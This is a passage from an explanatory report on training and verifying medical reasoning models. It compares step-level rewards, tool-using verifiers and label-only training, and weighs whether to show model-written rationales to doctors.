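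*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make the verifier less dependent on its memory. The verifier, Med-TIV, can search medical knowledge bases before judging whether a rationale contains an error. It learns from human judgements, with up to 20,000 examples in each round of training, half of them correct. The training deliberately uses judgements of whole rationales without labels for single steps. This saves expert time, but a verdict on a whole rationale doesn't show a developer which sentence to fix.

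Rewarding individual steps can also raise accuracy. In *FaithMed* (2026), it raised accuracy by 9.2 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 8.7 points for one with 4 billion. The gains were 6.1 and 5.3 points when the models had already been through ordinary fine-tuning. Rewarding only the final answer helped less, and adding a single reward for the whole chain of reasoning gave inconsistent results. These gains are in correct answers, so the steps would still need a separate check.

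### Training without rationales

A developer who can't check the rationales can train on only the questions and correct answers, and show users only the answer. False explanations then can't enter the training set or mislead users. The developer still has to check the answer key, but that takes far less time than checking every claim in 45,000 rationales.

The loss in accuracy from training on labels alone varies. In the Alberta experiment, the mid-sized student trained this way scored almost three points below Reason2Decide but above both versions of the older method (53.26 and 54.53), so rationales helped it only under Reason2Decide's training procedure. Because label-only training made Zhu and colleagues' model badly overconfident, a developer who chooses it should also adjust the model's confidence using a separate set of graded answers.

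A model trained without rationales can still reason before it answers. The label-only Qwen3-8B in the LIFT experiment answered 90% of GSM8K questions correctly when it reasoned first and 17% when it answered directly. For problems with many steps, the realistic choice is therefore whether to show the reasoning to the user. Medical exam questions often depend more on recall, so answering them directly may reduce accuracy less.

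Without an explanation, users also lose a way to catch errors. A doctor who sees only the answer and perhaps a confidence figure can't notice that the model misread a scan or overlooked the ferritin result. A list of sources that the doctor can open would restore some of that ability without any model-written argument, but somebody has to make sure the sources are relevant.

As a compromise, a developer could train the student to answer first and explain afterwards, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, and then cut off its output after the answer when it is in use. This could keep much of the benefit of rationales without showing users unchecked explanations. But the student might still have learned a false rule from the rationales, and it could apply that rule without writing it down.
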